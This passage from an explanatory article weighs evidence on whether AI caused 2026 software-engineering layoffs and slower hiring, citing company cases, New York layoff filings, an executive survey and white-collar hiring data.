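| Block, February | 4,000 | Founder Jack Dorsey said AI allowed smaller teams | Headcount had more than tripled in the pandemic, and the company was under financial pressure |
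| Snap, April | About 1,000 | Chief executive Evan Spiegel mainly cited AI | An activist investor had demanded cuts; 150 of the jobs were in augmented reality |
| Intuit, May | 3,000 | Journalists connected the cuts with new AI deals | The chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" |

Narayanan and Kapoor called this "AI washing" and wrote that every such story they had examined about software engineers followed the same pattern. AI may still contribute to layoffs at a company in financial trouble, since managers who need to save money may cut more jobs if they think agents can take over some of the work. But the cases show that a chief executive's statement about AI is weak evidence of why people lost their jobs.

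Official filings also show few layoffs attributed to AI. Since March 2025, companies that report mass layoffs in New York State have had to say whether AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none cited AI. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. The filings don't cover small layoffs or jobs that employers never advertised, and companies may have been reluctant to cite AI in them, though many executives readily credited AI when speaking to investors.

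A Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives found that 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Another 39% had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation. The survey appeared in January, so it can't show that the Davos forecast caused any of these cuts. It does support developers' worry that managers would act on exaggerated claims, and it is a reason the difference between "might" and "will" in a headline matters.

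Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI affects employment more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Dismissing engineers is expensive, and it removes the people who know how a company's systems work and can therefore direct the agents. They divided software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it to users. They wrote that AI was compressing the building stage, but that greater capability alone would not overcome the obstacles to automating the other two. Their evidence on what had happened by June is good, but the "won't" in their title is a forecast at least as confident as Amodei's.

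Hiring data for white-collar work as a whole fit this account. A November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and the report named AI only as a possible cause.

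That caution is justified. The decline dates from April 2023, more than two years before coding agents began to work well in Karpathy's view. The Decoder also cited a study that found the slump in jobs for coders, writers and other exposed workers had started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. AI can't have begun that slump, though it may have prolonged it. The pre-pandemic trend is also only one estimate of how many jobs there would otherwise have been. The 1.5 million covers far more than software engineers, so it doesn't measure how many of them AI has kept out of work.

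The figures nevertheless support Hassabis's impression at Davos that hiring was slowing, and they are consistent with Siemiatkowski's plan to shrink Klarna by not replacing people who leave. If we take the forecast to be about employment, the headlines about extinct and obsolete engineers have been wrong so far in 2026, but low unemployment among established engineers does little to help graduates looking for a first job.

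Cherny predicted on Rachitsky's podcast that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of December, an earlier deadline than that of the Davos forecast. The title was still in ordinary use in late November, when Rachitsky introduced Willison as a professional software engineer. Cherny told Platformer that companies might hire fewer engineers in the current sense of the job but would hire more of the "builders" who replaced them.
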